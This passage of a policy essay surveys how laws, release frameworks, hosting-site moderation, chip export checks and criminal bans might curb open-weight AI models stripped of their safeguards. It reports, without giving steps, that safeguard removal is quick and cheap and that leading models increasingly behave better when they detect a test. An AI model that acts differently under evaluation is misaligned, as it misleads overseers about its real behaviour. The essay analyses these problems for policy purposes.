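European law could in principle reach the people who alter those copies. Tse and colleagues note that someone who modifies a model becomes its "provider", with a provider's duties, if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest counting modifications that use more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Removing safeguards can take less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer, using a tiny fraction of that computing power. The rule is reasonable for a company that substantially retrains a model, but this test would miss almost everyone who removes a safeguard.

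The United States has relied more on its states. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. Both laws leave developers considerable freedom to choose their safeguards, so they mainly make it harder for developers to break their own commitments. The laws also face opposition from President Trump, who ordered the Justice Department the same month to challenge state AI laws.

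In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable federal rules on developing or releasing open-weight models. A year later, Amodei was still asking for mandatory tests before release, and the Sanders–Casar bill seemed unlikely to pass. The government can act without such a law. It barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, for example, but that order worked because Anthropic still had the weights.

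Courts can also hold developers liable after the harm is done, as the Foresight Institute proposes. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face is an early test. OpenAI is an easy target for liability because it has money, a known address and a reputation to protect, while an anonymous uploader may have none of these. Tse and colleagues say it is still unsettled who is responsible when one person modifies an open-weight model and another uses it to do harm.

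Even for developers within the law's reach, regulators need tests that are hard to cheat. Tse and colleagues report that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to cheat emissions tests, while a model may learn to behave better in tests without anyone intending it. The official results are misleading either way. Measuring emissions in ordinary traffic exposed the cheating in cars. The equivalent for AI would be to examine how a model behaves in real use, which is possible for a closed model if the company cooperates, but very difficult for an open-weight model on private computers.

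These laws mainly affect developers who might leave out safeguards to compete. If every developer that sells in Europe has to pay for safeguards, none gains an advantage there by omitting them. The laws have much less effect on a developer that has no business in Europe or the United States, and almost none on a malicious user who already has a copy.

### Stricter rules before the weights are public

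Many of the best open-weight models come from China. Özcan and colleagues note that China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover both open and closed models, but focus on issues such as content control, intellectual property and users' rights rather than dangerous new abilities. It is therefore encouraging that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, has helped to write a detailed framework for deciding when to release weights. Tse and colleagues drew it up for Z.ai and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation.

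Tse and colleagues mainly recommend setting a lower limit on dangerous abilities for open-weight models than for closed ones. An ability that is acceptable in a closed model, which its developer can monitor and withdraw, may be unacceptable in an open-weight one. They also want developers to judge an open-weight model by the most harm a well-resourced group could do with it after altering it, rather than by how it behaves at release.

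The framework compares a model's danger with society's ability to withstand the harm. The danger depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, and what it can do. Good computer security and DNA screening, for example, help society withstand harm. A model is too dangerous to release when the three danger factors together exceed what society can withstand. Developers then place each model in one of three zones.

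| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is acceptable even if people remove the safeguards | Publishes the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further precautions | Releases in stages, or gives access only to approved users |
| Red | The model crosses a line such as serious help with biological weapons | Suspends the release |

This is a good approach because it assumes people will remove the safeguards. It also lets a developer publish a model later, once defenders have prepared, without pretending that the model has become safer. Testing would be lightest for models well behind the best closed ones, which would spare universities and small companies, as Amodei's proposal does.

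The framework has no numerical limits, however, and relies on developers' "holistic judgment". Two honest companies could put the same model in different zones, and a company that wanted to publish its model would have an incentive to choose green. Özcan and colleagues had already complained that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. It is also unclear whose resilience should count. A country with excellent hospitals and computer security might be able to absorb a model's risk, but the weights will be equally available in countries that can't.

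Z.ai's own conduct shows what the framework might achieve. Tse and colleagues cite the company's GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, but Z.ai held back the weights for only two weeks, and Anthropic later got past the safeguards quite easily. It is at least debatable whether the model belonged in the green zone. Z.ai made that decision under rules it had helped write, and no one outside the company could overrule it.

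A voluntary framework can help a careful developer avoid mistakes, and it gives governments something specific to write into law. But a developer that expects to gain by publishing first can ignore it.

### What hosting sites allow

Most people who use an altered model get it from a website, and the largest such site is Hugging Face. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, counted over 2.9 million models there in July 2026. Restricting altered models on the site might stop people who lack the skill to alter a model themselves, or who would not bother to search elsewhere.

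Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in early October the company took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had advertised it for offensive hacking. Other altered models by the same uploader stayed online, as did similarly advertised models by other people. The company did not explain why it had removed one and not the others.

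One difficulty is that the policy depends on what a model is for. Removing a model's refusals doesn't prove it was designed for crime, since security researchers want models without refusals too. An uploader can also get around a rule about purpose by deleting the word "offensive" from the description, without making the model any less dangerous. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* describes a more thorough approach, in which the company considers a project's configuration, marketing and documentation, the sites it links to and the kind of support its makers provide. This approach is harder to fool, but a person has to review each project, and Hugging Face hosts millions of them.

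Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, call moderating AI models one of the trickiest problems online platforms have faced, because a model can both contain forbidden material and serve as a general tool. Moderators can check whether a video breaks the rules by watching it, but they can't learn everything a model might do by looking at its weights.

That excuse is weaker when a tool's purpose is obvious. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found tools on the site made specifically to produce fake nude images of American politicians and other public figures, which Hugging Face's policy clearly forbids. The company had removed some similar tools after earlier investigations, but many remained. It appears to remove them mainly when journalists complain, so a tool stays up until somebody finds it.

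The site also runs some models on its own computers, through a service called Spaces, where it could screen requests and results much as Anthropic does. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that AI Forensics asked nine of the most popular image-editing tools on Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven did. The nonprofit then put up a tool that recorded requests without producing images. The tool received 1,081 requests in a week, and 73% were sexual, although nothing about it advertised such a use. Only 3% of the Spaces that AI Forensics audited moderated their output.

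These results are more damaging to Hugging Face than the altered models are. The company can't control a model once people have downloaded it, but it could put a filter on its own computers immediately. The requests also suggest a filter would do some good, because people who use a free browser tool are less likely than professional criminals to set up a model at home.

Commercial pressure has sometimes worked where a site's own rules did not. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai, another hosting site, banned models of real people because payment processors insisted. Very few companies process card payments, and a business that loses access to them is in serious trouble. But Civitai announced the ban in advance, and its users organised to save the models and upload them to Hugging Face. Makers of altered language models also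 expect takedowns. WXXI News reports that the creator of one tool for removing safeguards is working to keep it available even if hosting sites take down the models people make with it.

A ban by one site therefore mostly moves the models elsewhere, while a ban by all the large sites would at least make them harder to find. That would hinder careless and curious people, but an objector who believes in unrestricted AI would look for another source, as would a criminal. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face may make pressure more effective, because a large company has more to lose from a lawsuit or an angry government. But the main place to get open-weight models now belongs to the dominant seller of AI chips, which has a commercial interest in people downloading as many models as possible.

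### Chips and where they go

Chips come closest to meeting the conditions for effective control. A few companies design advanced AI chips, fewer can manufacture them, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Since 2022 the United States has used this concentration to restrict China's access to the best chips, the policy that Amodei wants to tighten.

Export controls depend on knowing where the chips end up, but smugglers can ship them through another country. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some way of verifying their location. If a chip that was supposed to be in Malaysia appeared to be in China, the authorities would be alerted. A chip's location is much easier to check than what it is calculating, and the check would not require the chip to stop working.

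Nvidia objects to going further. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that its chips should have no kill switches or backdoors, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. He compared such plans to the Clipper chip, a 1990s attempt to give the American government access to encrypted telephone calls, which failed after researchers found flaws and the public objected. Nvidia may also lose Chinese customers. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market. A location check is less intrusive than a kill switch, but buyers who suspect that a chip has either may suspect it has both, and may prefer a Chinese chip without them.

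The security objection is serious for any chip that outsiders can switch off, but less serious for one that only reports its approximate location. The commercial objection depends on who the competitors are. Nvidia would lose little if every maker of advanced chips had to include the check, but American law can't require Huawei to do so.

Chip controls affect governments and large companies that want to train their own leading models, including any that would omit the safeguards. They can also limit how many copies of a very large model someone can run. They don't affect a person who removes the safeguards from a small model on a laptop, or a group that can rent enough computing power from a company that bought its chips legally.

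### Making some tools a crime

The remaining option is to punish people who possess or supply unsafe systems. In February 2025, the British government announced that it would criminalize possessing, creating or distributing AI tools designed to generate images of child sexual abuse, with up to five years in prison. By June 2026, according to Transformer, Parliament had also passed a law against distributing tools for making sexual images of people without their consent, but that law was not yet in force. Laws like these let the police act before anyone has made an image, just as they can arrest someone for having a bomb before it is planted.

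Bans work best when the tool has no legitimate use. A model trained specifically to produce abuse images is easy to define, and nobody has a good reason to own one. But people could have harmless reasons to use a language model that refuses nothing. Hugging Face's security staff might need one to investigate a break-in, and a novelist might find it less annoying. A law against all such models would turn many harmless people into criminals, and would probably be as hard to enforce as the Foresight Institute feared.

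An overly broad legal definition has already caused trouble in biology. Epstein and colleagues describe a 2004 American law that made it a crime to produce the smallpox virus without permission, punishable by 25 years to life in prison and a fine of up to $2 million. Congress defined the virus to include anything with at least 85% of its gene sequence, which arguably covered the related virus used in the smallpox vaccine. DNA companies worried that they might commit a serious crime by filling an ordinary order. Two years later, a government advisory board recommended repealing the law.

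Possession laws can deter the curious, and some objectors who would break a website's rules but not risk prison. They have less effect on somebody planning a murder, for whom an extra five years may not matter. They still give the police a reason to investigate that person early, if the police find out about the model. But people can run these models at home without an internet connection, so the police may find one only when they search a computer for some other reason.

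Laws against supplying altered models could be more efficient, because a few accounts provide most of the downloads. Prosecuting a handful of people who knowingly supply models for crime would be far easier than searching a million laptops, and might discourage others from taking their place. But the law would need to define the crime narrowly enough to spare ordinary researchers. Some uploaders will also be anonymous or live in countries that don't cooperate, and convictions would not delete the copies people already have.
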